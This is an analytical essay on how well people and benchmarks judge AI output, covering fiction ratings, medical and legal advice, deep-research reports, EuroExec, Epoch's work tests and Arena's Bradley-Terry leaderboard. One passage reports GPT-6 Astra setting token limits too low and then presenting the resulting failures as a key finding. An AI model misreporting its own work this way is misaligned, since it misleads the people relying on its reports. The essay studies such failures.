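The study had enough readers to measure each story's average rating quite precisely, but six stories are too few to show that ChatGPT generally writes better stories than people do. Each AI story shared a theme with one human story, making three pairs. If there were no general difference, and stories varied in quality only by luck, the AI story would still come out ahead in all three pairs one time in eight, however many people read them. Adding 50 more pairs would give a better test of whether there is a general difference.

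The finding about labels doesn't have this weakness. Readers saw the same stories under both labels, so differences between the stories can't explain why the ones labelled as human did better. The finding also agrees with earlier research described in the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), in which people gave poor ratings to stories they were told an AI had written, regardless of who wrote them.

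Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared unlabelled human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. The participants chose to take the quiz, so they may not be typical readers, but the figure is close to the 57% of general readers' choices that favoured prompted text on quality.

### Can readers tell that an AI wrote it?

In another part of *Bot or not*, 905 people saw both kinds of story and guessed who had written each one. According to the preprint, they did no better than chance. Accuracy increased with self-reported knowledge of AI, but not of fiction.

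People also have difficulty distinguishing human from AI writing in other kinds of text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of news articles and couldn't reliably tell the two apart. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people did better than chance at identifying whether a human or a language model had written a justification for a choice, but their accuracy stayed below 75%.

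These averages can hide a minority who are very good at detecting AI-generated text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, found that people who frequently use ChatGPT for writing detect it accurately. This fits the result in *Bot or not* and suggests that people learn to recognise AI writing mainly by reading a lot of it. A novelist who never uses a chatbot may miss signs that are obvious to an office worker who uses one every day.

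### Why the experts changed sides

The experts may perceive quality that general readers miss. If so, they should switch to preferring the AI's writing when it improves, and still agree with one another. They did switch after fine-tuning, and their agreement about quality rose from a kappa of 0.41 for prompted text to 0.67 for fine-tuned text. If they had mainly been agreeing about a recognisable AI style, their agreement should have fallen once that style disappeared.

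The experts' different reactions to the prompted models also support this explanation. Pangram missed only about five of the 150 prompted excerpts, so it must have detected nearly all of Claude's, but the experts chose Claude's excerpts more than twice as often as GPT-4o's. Claude's style may have been harder for them to recognise than for Pangram, but it is at least as likely that they thought Claude wrote better.

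People's preferences are the only evidence that the fine-tuned excerpts were better, so the experts' choices on quality can't show both that the writing improved and that experts are good at noticing improvement. Their choices on style are easier to check because every reader could see the original passage. With prompted text, experts chose the human imitation 71% of the time while general readers were evenly split, which suggests that general readers missed something about the authors' voices. With fine-tuned text, general readers chose the AI imitation 80% of the time, so they could perceive a resemblance when it was strong enough.

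Alternatively, the experts may recognise AI style and penalise it, which would also explain why their objection vanished when they could no longer recognise the style. But if the fine-tuned excerpts were only as good as the human ones, removing the penalty should have led experts to choose each about half the time. They chose the AI 58% of the time for quality and 74% for style, so the fine-tuned excerpts must also have had some merits of their own. On quality, the excess over half is small enough that the loss of a penalty could still account for most of the change.

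If readers dislike prompted excerpts because they recognise AI style, then general readers who use chatbots every day should dislike them about as much as the experts did, and experts who rarely use chatbots should mind them less. Researchers could test this by asking both groups how often they use chatbots.

Recognising the style would not in itself make the experts' judgment prejudiced. Like the flash fiction editor, they may have been tired of phrases they would also reject in a human story, and the spaghetti noodle comparison would be awkward whoever wrote it. The experts in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment saw no labels. To test whether experts also dislike machine authorship itself, researchers could show them the same prompted excerpt with different labels, as *Bot or not* did with general readers.

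The third explanation is that general readers want ease and clarity, while experts want a distinctive voice. In its simplest form, this predicts that general readers will like the text less when it is changed to suit experts. But both groups favored the AI's writing more after fine-tuning, even though some of the fine-tuned excerpts were stranger and harder to follow. General readers also agreed so little with one another that they didn't seem to share one standard.

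A weaker version of this explanation fits better. Both groups may value voice and clarity but weight them differently, and fine-tuning may have improved voice without losing too much clarity. This would explain why both groups came to prefer the AI's writing, why general readers still preferred it by a wider margin, and why fine-tuning shifted the experts' preferences so much more than the general readers'.

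The experts didn't reject writing simply because a machine had produced it, since they often chose machine-written text when they didn't know its source. It is less clear how much they objected to prompted text because it was badly written and how much because they had grown tired of its style. Researchers could learn more by having an editor replace only the clichés in some prompted excerpts and asking both groups to compare the edited versions with the originals. If experts preferred the edited versions and individual general readers showed no consistent preference, the clichés would be a flaw that general readers couldn't perceive. If general readers consistently preferred the originals, they would be noticing the clichés and enjoying them.

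## Answers that users lack the knowledge to check

Readers can learn to spot a stale image in a story from the text alone. The quality of advice, research reports and professional work depends partly on factual accuracy, which readers often have to check against another source, such as a drug handbook or a cited paper. There is still no answer key for the whole text, but individual facts in it, such as a drug dose, can be wrong however they are worded.

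An evaluator can misjudge an AI-generated text because they lack knowledge, because they lack time, or because nobody can know the answer yet. A patient reading a hospital's advice may not know enough to see that a dose is wrong, which makes the advice what economists call a credence good. A pharmacist knows enough, but may miss the error when approving forty leaflets in a morning. An extra hour would help the pharmacist find it, but would not help the patient. On the day the patient goes home, neither of them can tell whether the treatment will work, however long they study the advice.

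### Medical and legal advice

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 300 people rated answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform had written some of the answers. A language model had written the others, and physicians had labelled the model's answers as high or low in accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and satisfactory than the doctors' answers, and rated the inaccurate ones about as highly as the doctors'. They were also quite willing to follow advice that could have harmed them.

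The participants may have had some sense of accuracy, since the accurate AI answers clearly beat the doctors' answers and the inaccurate ones roughly tied with them, but it was too weak to deter them from following bad advice. The comparison with doctors is also slightly unfair, because doctors answering strangers online may write only a few lines, and participants may have favored the AI answers for their length and polish. To isolate accuracy, researchers could show people two versions of the same answer that differ only in the dose.

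Lay people also like legal advice from language models. In *Objection Overruled!* (2025), Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues ran three experiments with 288 people in total. Participants who didn't know who had written the advice were more willing to act on the model's than on a lawyer's. Another experiment found that people could tell the two apart more often than chance, so the preference doesn't depend on the texts being indistinguishable. However, willingness to act on the advice doesn't show that it was right or wrong. If the model's advice was sound and easier to follow, the participants chose well. The medical study is more worrying because physicians had checked the answers.

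### Five experts and six report writers

Experts could check these answers, but they are slow and don't always agree. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied how experts judge "deep research" systems, which search the scientific literature and write long reports with citations. They hired five annotators, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science, the subject of the questions, and one in mathematics.

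For each question, an annotator read reports from three of six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each question took 45 to 50 minutes on average. The 200 questions gave 600 pairs of reports, and two annotators judged each pair.

The two annotators gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs. Hwang and colleagues counted a pair as a disagreement even if one annotator called a tie and the other named a winner. They report that agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases earn half credit, but half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%, so this can't be right as described. The number would fit full credit, which would mean that the annotators picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs and more often disagreed about whether there was a winner. The annotators agreed much more when Hwang and colleagues looked only at a strong, a middling and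 a weak system, so agreement also depends on which systems are compared.

These medals were collected to check an automatic benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2. A model judge scores each report on coverage (whether it includes the necessary points), relevance (the share of paragraphs that address the question), citation precision (the share of citations that support their claims), and citation recall (the share of claims that are fully supported). The overall score is the average of the four. Researchers commonly validate such a score by checking whether the reports that score higher are the ones people prefer.

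Unreliable individual verdicts can still rank whole systems correctly. If 60% of verdicts favour the better of two systems, the majority of 100 independent verdicts will be right about 97% of the time. But combining verdicts reduces only random error. If no annotator opens the cited papers, all 100 will miss the same invented finding.

Hwang and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which, ignoring ties, is

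τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 if half the pairs agree. Between the benchmark's ranking of the six systems and the annotators', τ was 0.40. On individual reports it was 0.25. Without Elicit, a commercial system whose reports the annotators liked less than the benchmark did, the ranking of systems reached 0.70. There is a reason to suspect the Elicit results, because the researchers had reformatted every report and may have spoiled Elicit's presentation. But they noticed the problem after seeing the data, and with five systems, reversing one pair moves τ by 0.2. The case for using preferences to rank systems therefore rests more on the arithmetic of averaging than on these correlations.

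### Why preferences can't validate a single criterion

The benchmark's overall score matched the annotators' preferences on 51.6% of pairs, nearly as often as the annotators matched each other. Its relevance measure matched them on only 34.5%, about what random guessing would achieve when either report can win or the two can tie. The relevance measure may still be valid, because an expert choosing the better report weighs everything at once and may prefer the one with better coverage even if it has a few irrelevant paragraphs.

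A perfect measure would also look poor in this test. Suppose an expert gives equal weight to four unrelated criteria, so that the difference between two reports is d = d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄. The correlation between d₁ and d is then 1/√4 = 0.5. If the differences follow a normal distribution, d₁ and d have the same sign with probability

1/2 + arcsin(0.5)/π = 2/3.

A perfect measure of the first criterion would therefore fail to match the expert's preference one time in three. Matching preferences doesn't prove that a measure is good either, since a "relevance" score that actually measured citation quality might match them better than one that measured relevance.

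Hwang and colleagues therefore had the annotators rate the reports directly on each criterion. Annotators flagged irrelevant passages, rated coverage from 1 to 5, and checked the citations behind five to eight central claims in each report. Then they ranked the reports overall, as before. They did this for two sets of questions. For the "near-expert" set, four annotators each judged reports on five existing questions in or near their field. For the "deep-expert" set, all five annotators each wrote five new questions about topics they knew intimately, often from their own research.

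| Benchmark's measure | Near experts: match with preference | Near experts: match with direct rating | Deep experts: match with preference | Deep experts: match with direct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

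The coverage measure showed little or no useful agreement with preferences, but it agreed fairly well with the experts' own ratings of coverage. Comparing with expert ratings instead of preferences helped the citation measures less, partly because the experts and the model judge had often checked different claims. In a follow-up where both checked the same claims, they agreed 75% of the time on citation precision and 69% on citation recall, and the model judge was usually more lenient.

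The direct ratings also help explain why experts disagree. One annotator's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another annotator cared much more about whether claims had support. Two such annotators could agree about every fact in two reports and still prefer different ones.

### Closer to the expert's own speciality

On overall preference, the benchmark's model judge agreed with near experts 65.0% of the time and with deep experts, who know the subject better, 57.3% of the time. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the model judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist.

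This is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly. They come from 60 and 75 pairs, so even if we treat the pairs as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, slightly more than the difference itself. The questions, one of the systems and the group of annotators also changed between the two sets. On relevance, the deep experts instead agreed more with the benchmark.

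In a follow-up, annotators looked again at passages where they and the model judge had disagreed about relevance, this time with the model's reasons. Near experts and deep experts both insisted on their own answer in 15% to 17% of cases. Near experts accepted the model's answer significantly more often than deep experts, who tended to say that both answers were defensible. The near experts may have been correcting real mistakes, or they may have been swayed by a confident explanation into abandoning good judgments. To find out which, someone would have to judge the passages' relevance without seeing either answer.

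Even these experts had limited time. Rating the criteria lengthened the average comparison from under 50 minutes to 90, and the annotators still checked only a handful of claims per report. A user who wants a quick answer will probably check fewer. Users who miss an invented citation usually lack time rather than knowledge, since anyone can look up whether a paper exists, although it may take a specialist to see that a real paper doesn't support the claim. Researchers could measure the effect of time by having the same annotators judge the same reports twice, once with 15 minutes and once with three hours.

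### Executive decisions

The company Sovrano AI spent far more time on its experts. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 professionals in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on. Each question describes a European business situation in about 200 words and gives a goal but no steps. For example, a personnel decision in Germany might require consulting the works council, which represents the employees. The professionals also wrote a checklist for each of their own questions, listing five to ten things a good answer must do.

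Two experts graded every answer without knowing which model had written it. They marked the checklist, scored five general qualities from 1 to 5, and ranked the answers. Grading six answers to one question took about five hours, and all the grading took over 4,000 hours. Arnal and colleagues count a question as solved if the answer meets at least 60% of the checklist and averages at least 3 on the general qualities. For 33 questions, the question's author also wrote an ideal answer, and two other experts graded it blind alongside the models' answers.

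| Writer | Questions solved | Ranked first | General qualities (1–5) | Checklist met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert (33 questions) | 92.4% | 74.2% | 4.33 | 94.9% |
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 49.5% | 4.14 | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 22.5% | 3.91 | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 9.4% | 3.78 | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 7.9% | 3.64 | 47.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 5.0% | 3.41 | 42.9% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 5.7% | 3.04 | 37.8% |

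The human experts scored far above the best model, but they were answering their own questions and had written the checklists used to grade them, so they were unlikely to miss much. On the general qualities, where knowing the checklist helped less, they were only 0.19 points ahead of Fable 5, though the two averages cover different sets of questions. A better comparison would use answers by other professionals who hadn't seen the checklists.

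Arnal and colleagues also selected the questions for difficulty. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each one, and the question's author had to rewrite the question or the checklist until the model met no more than 60% of the items. This took about 30 attempts on average. An author can pass this test by posing a harder problem, but also by adding requirements that few people would think of. The 56.9% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often Fable 5 would satisfy an executive with an ordinary question. It also depends on the pass mark, because Fable 5 met 61.9% of the checklist items on average, just above the 60% needed to pass.

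The ranking of the models is much more reliable than the pass rates. When two experts ranked the same answers, τ was only 0.34, meaning they agreed on the order of about ten of the fifteen possible pairs. Yet every model differed clearly from the next in average score, and Arnal and colleagues estimate that 100 questions would have been enough to show these differences at the 1% level. Unlike the report study, this one has enough data to show unreliable individual verdicts producing a stable ranking.

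Experts agreed somewhat more on the checklist (τ = 0.43). Checking an answer for a written requirement, such as consulting the works council, depends less on personal taste than scoring its reasoning does. A grader who doesn't know the German rule can also learn it from the checklist and see whether the answer mentions it.

### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, graded models by the standard it applies to its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October version of the test in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, analysing data centres and planning research. Each model got its own workspace, roughly the context a new employee would get, and one attempt with no human help.

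In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that work by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each satisfied, on average, 65% of the rubric items on which Epoch would judge an employee. They warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the satisfied items may have been the easy ones and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if an employee had submitted it.

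GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone reading only the write-up could easily mistake this for an interesting result. An experienced researcher might be suspicious, but would have to check the experiment's settings to be sure, which takes time as well as knowledge. By contrast, anyone could see that Fable 5.1's cluttered chart was harder to read than the one Epoch's designer made.

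In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. The November *Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Fable 5.2's score as 174, a record at the time.

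In October the earlier versions tied on the work and had similar index scores, 166 for Fable 5.1 and 169 for GPT-6 Astra. So the index can show that two models are about equally capable, but not that either does acceptable work. One reason is that benchmarks often favour tasks that are easy to grade, while Epoch's tasks also require judgment, such as how to interpret an experiment. The October tie on the work is also imprecise. If the 11 tasks count equally, one task on which one model got full marks and the other got zero would change the difference between their averages by 9 points.

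Epoch's choice of tasks also affects what "none met the standard" means. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and it now partly automates that step. If an organisation drops each task once models can do it, models will always fail the tasks that remain, however much of the work they already do.

### Before anyone knows how it turns out

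An Epoch editor can check a report against its data, but a *EuroExec* grader has no way to find out whether a company that followed the advice would have prospered. The checklist records what an experienced person thinks a good decision requires. To find out how far experts can be misled before the results are known, researchers need to collect their ratings of the proposals, carry the proposals out, and ask the experts to rate them again.

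Si and colleagues (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, did this with research ideas. In an earlier blind study, experts had judged ideas from a language model more novel than ideas from human researchers. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers, randomly assigned each an idea written by an expert or by the model, and had them carry it out. Reviewers scored the results, and the team compared these scores with those the same ideas had received as proposals. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) sets out the average changes:

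| Quality | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

As proposals, the AI ideas scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. After the experiments, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. That final difference is not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better. But the AI ideas' scores fell significantly further on all four qualities, which is good evidence that experts had overrated them relative to the human ideas.

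Stricter reviewing of finished research probably doesn't explain the drop in the model's scores, because it would have lowered the human ideas' scores too, and three of those four scores hardly moved. The analysis also ruled out changes that the researchers made to the ideas while carrying them out. The way the model's ideas were selected may partly explain the drop. The system produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ran a tournament to find the most promising. An idea can win such a tournament because it is good, or because its weaknesses don't show in a proposal. The more ideas compete, the more likely it is that at least one has well-hidden weaknesses.

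More expertise would not have fully prevented reviewers from overrating the effectiveness of the AI ideas, because they were already experts and the experiments that would show whether an idea worked hadn't happened yet. Novelty, however, depends mainly on what other people have already published, and running the experiment doesn't change that. So when the AI ideas lost a point for novelty, reviewers had probably learned something from the finished work that they could have found out earlier, such as that a method with an unfamiliar name was an old one. Researchers could test this by giving new reviewers a week with each proposal and the relevant literature before anyone carries it out. If their novelty scores were already a point lower, the first reviewers had lacked time or knowledge. If their effectiveness scores stayed as high as before, only the experiment could correct that error.

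## What a preference score measures

Few evaluators can wait months for results or pay specialists for hours of reading. It is much faster and cheaper to ask many people which of two answers they prefer and turn their votes into a score for each model. The best-known scores of this kind come from Arena, a public leaderboard that started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Anyone can type in a request, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie.

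In late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1527 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon came second with 1520, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came 22nd with 1488.

### From votes to scores

Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each competitor has a strength, and that the ratio of two strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. If A is twice as strong as B, A wins two votes for every one that B wins. Arena's scale turns these ratios into differences, so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If A's score is a and B's is b, then

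P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A 100-point lead raises the leader's chance to 64%, and a 400-point lead raises it to 91%. Carbon leads Argon by 7 points, so it would win about 51 of every 100 votes between them. It would win only about 56 of every 100 against Kimi K3, which ranks 21 places lower.

With two models and no ties, we can work out the gap directly:

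a − b = 400 × log₁₀(A's wins / B's wins).

With hundreds of models, a computer looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) describes this as a logistic regression in which each vote is a row of numbers, with 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 1,000 points to every model would not change the probability of any vote.

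The fitted scores account for the strength of each model's opponents. A plain win rate is simpler, but it would overrate a model that was mostly compared with weak ones. The fitted scores also allow comparisons between models that were never paired directly. If A beats B by two to one and B beats C by three to one, the formula predicts that A will beat C by six to one.

That prediction can be wrong if the method's conditions aren't met. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists them: the votes must be a representative sample, some chain of comparisons must link every pair of models, and if model A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C. The ranking can also depend on the method used. *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (University of Michigan, 2025) reports that the four ranking methods researchers tested could produce different results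 from the same votes.

### When voters want different things

Suppose models A and B answer the same requests, and that 90% of the voters are general readers, who choose A's answer 60% of the time. The other 10% are experts, who choose A's answer only 20% of the time. A's overall share of the vote is

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56.

| Voters | Votes for A | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| General readers | 60% | +70 |
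| Experts | 20% | −241 |
| Everyone together | 56% | +42 |

The leaderboard would put A 42 points ahead, although the experts prefer B by four to one. With 10,000 votes from the same mix of people, the margin of error would shrink to about 7 points either way, but A's estimated lead would still be close to 42. B would take the lead only if experts made up more than a quarter of the voters.

The same 42 points could come from a population in which everyone slightly prefers A, or from one in which 56% always choose A and 44% always choose B. Someone deciding which model will suit them needs to know which is true, but can't tell from the score.

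Pooling the votes is still right for some purposes. If a company has to pick one model to write bedtime stories for this mix of people, and cares equally about how often each of them gets the story they prefer, 56% is the figure it needs. Pooling also works well when all the voters are trying to judge the same thing and make independent mistakes. It works badly if the experts chose B because A's answers contain wrong doses, since the general readers, who outnumber the experts nine to one, voted without knowing about errors they would want to know about.

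A vote also doesn't record how much the choice matters to the voter. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Suppose the information mildly annoys 80 students, who each lose 1 unit of benefit, and helps another 20, who each gain 50 units. Including it produces a net benefit of 920 units, but the students would vote against it by 80 to 20.

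Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from such choices alone, even with unlimited votes. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the scores do put the answers in the right order if people's departures from the average opinion are random in the same way for every answer and independent from one answer to the next. Hidden qualities are likely to violate this assumption, because experts and general readers may agree about most answers but disagree sharply about the few with a flaw only the experts can perceive.

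### How the other options change the result

When voters have different preferences, the scores can also depend on which other answers are in the comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, Bradley-Terry scores put answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives. The result also applies to reward models, which developers commonly train on people's choices using the same formula.

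For example, suppose 60% of voters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by the same margin. But everyone prefers B to C, so B wins an average of 70% of its votes across the two matchups, while A wins 60%. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these votes puts B about 53 points ahead of A, although most voters prefer A to B. If we remove C, A leads by 70 points.

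*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a known failure of Borda-like rules, since they can pass over an option that would beat every other option head to head. B may still be the better choice here if everyone has to receive the same answer, because 40% of voters rank A last and nobody ranks B last. But someone who reads that B "won" would probably assume that most people preferred it to A.

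Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a way to detect disagreement of this kind. Their model estimates the range of scores that different voters might give an answer, rather than a single score. They used a dataset in which some voters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. When they trained the model on only one kind of vote, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. When they mixed the two kinds without labels, the figure fell to 53%. A developer could treat such a fall as a warning that the votes don't reflect a single standard, but would still have to find out what the standards were and decide which to follow.

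### Length and formatting

Voters can also agree for reasons that have little to do with an answer's content. In August 2024, Li and colleagues at LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, published an analysis of four features of style: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. They found that length had by far the largest effect on votes.

To separate style from substance, they added these features to the regression. If we consider only length, the new equation is

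log-odds that A wins = (A's strength − B's strength) + γ × (A's length − B's length) / (A's length + B's length).

The computer estimates γ, the effect of length, together with the strengths. Because the difference in length is divided by the total length, 20 extra words count for much more between two short answers than between two long ones. Suppose A's answers are usually 600 words long and B's 200, so the fraction is 0.5. If A leads by 70 points and the estimated effect of length is 100 points per unit, length accounts for 50 points of the lead. With the remaining 20 points, A would win 53% of votes between answers of equal length.

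The correction moved two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B. By October 2026, Arena's text leaderboard showed the corrected scores by default, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

However, an answer can be long because it contains more of what the user needs. Suppose people ask about a persistent cough, and the longer answers tend to include the symptoms that should send them to a doctor. Voters may choose those answers because of the warnings, but the regression has no variable for warnings, so it attributes their effect to length and lowers the score of any model that regularly includes them. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a step-by-step explanation of a reasoning question, which makes an answer both longer and better.

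To measure the effect of length alone, researchers could pad an answer with sentences that add no information and see how often people prefer it to the original. Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomised trials of this kind.

Even a perfect experiment wouldn't settle which features should count. Headings may help a patient find the right paragraph of a hospital leaflet, so a voter who rewards them isn't making a mistake. In the widow's story, length and rhythm are part of what makes it good or bad. Removing the effect of style is appropriate only if we have already decided that style has no value to the user.

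The correction also leaves in the effect of anything it doesn't measure. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended it to cover sentiment because newer models seemed more emotionally expressive and might have been gaining votes that way. But counting headings or cheerful words doesn't detect an invented reference in a fluent paragraph. If voters don't notice such errors either, two models with the same style but very different accuracy could get the same corrected score.

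### Llama 4 and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

In April 2025, Meta entered its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, on Arena's leaderboard in a different version from the one it released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons, added the public version to the leaderboard, and promised to update its policies.

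The experimental version's score came from real votes and described how often Arena's voters chose its answers, but people were using that score to judge a different model. The episode also suggests that a company can tune a model to these voters, although we can't tell from it how much worse the answers were in other respects.

Later that month, Singh and colleagues published a much broader criticism based on data from two million battles. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10. Companies could keep the results of these tests private and publish only the score of the version they chose to release. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

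| Dispute | Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from testing many variants | In simulations, about 100 points from 10 variants, or about 50 from 20 | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive |
| One model entered twice | Scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between | The margins of error overlap, so the scores don't really differ |
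| Open models' share of the data | 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones | 40.9% for all open models |
| Training on Arena data | Win rate rises from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test called ArenaHard | ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and a model judge, so it isn't Arena |
| Who could test privately | A few favoured companies, under an unstated policy | Any company, under a policy published in March 2024 |

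The largest disagreement is over the gain from private testing, and it is partly about whether to count only luck or also real differences between variants. Suppose a company enters 50 identical models, each of which gets 3,000 votes. Chance typically shifts each score by about 6 points, so the luckiest model will score about 14 points too high on average, which is close to LMArena's figure. The simulations by Singh and colleagues gave the variants different underlying strengths, so the best score combined luck with real differences. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the size of those differences arbitrarily. The two simulated figures also conflict, since the gain from testing 20 variants is half the gain from testing 10, when it should be larger.

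If a company tests 20 variants and releases the one people like best, it deserves most of the higher score, because the released model really is more popular. The advantage may still be unfair to a competitor that could test only one variant. Pleasing Arena's voters also helps users less when those voters miss errors.

Cohere entered the same model twice, and the two copies scored 17 points apart. LMArena is right that this difference is well within chance. Its critics are also right that a company shouldn't be able to enter several copies and publish the best result, because the best of several scores tends to be higher by chance alone.

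The argument about open models is mostly about definitions. People can download an open-weight model, while a fully open-source model also comes with materials such as its training data or code. Adding the paper's percentages for the two kinds gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' more important finding is that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, which they could use to learn what Arena's users ask.

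LMArena is right that a gain on ArenaHard isn't a gain on Arena. Singh and colleagues note that the two had a correlation of 98.6%, but a test that ranks ordinary models well can still mislead once someone optimises for it, as with generative perplexity. To settle the point, someone would have to enter the fine-tuned models on Arena.

### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each company to about three variants at a time. Arena hasn't done either. Under its policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can test multiple variants if Arena has capacity, and Arena sends the results only to the company testing them.

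Other changes address parts of the criticism. If a company tested a model privately before releasing it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The company couldn't have used these votes to choose between variants, so they gradually reduce the effect of any luck in the old ones. A company that offers a model on Arena shortly before its official release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, which addresses the kind of confusion Meta caused.

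Arena also changed how it reports uncertainty. It used to show the best rank within a model's margin of error, which favoured new models with few votes. It now shows each model's rank by score, along with the best and worst ranks the model could plausibly have. Arena may list a model after 1,000 votes, though it usually collects more. At 1,000 votes, the margin of error would be roughly 22 points either way, a range wider than the 39 points between first and 22nd place in November.

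In May 2026, Arena started counting votes from the 10% of ordinary one-model chats that it had been turning into battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena now corrects for both biases in the same way as it corrects for length. The correction for position is safer than the one for length, because being on the left can't make an answer better. The correction for company is less certain, because an answer that fits well with the earlier conversation may be more useful.

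Two newer leaderboards rely less on what people say they prefer. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks, using signals such as whether users download the files or have to repeat a request. The Alignment Index, added in October, checks for unauthorised actions, false attributions and claims that unfinished work is finished. These measures can catch problems that a voter would miss, but they also have faults. Until September, Agent Arena's score for responding to corrections counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit.

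Arena also has an "Expert" leaderboard, introduced in November 2025, for which it selects the 5.5% of prompts that seem to need the most specialised reasoning. It counts the votes of whoever sent those prompts, whether or not they are experts. Some of them probably are, but a patient can paste in a difficult question about a scan without being able to judge the answer.

### A competitor's alternative

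Surge AI, which runs a rival leaderboard, argues that Arena's voters skim for two seconds and reward length, bold text and emojis. It reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake tin is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Anyone can check that the rectangular tin actually has nearly twice the area.

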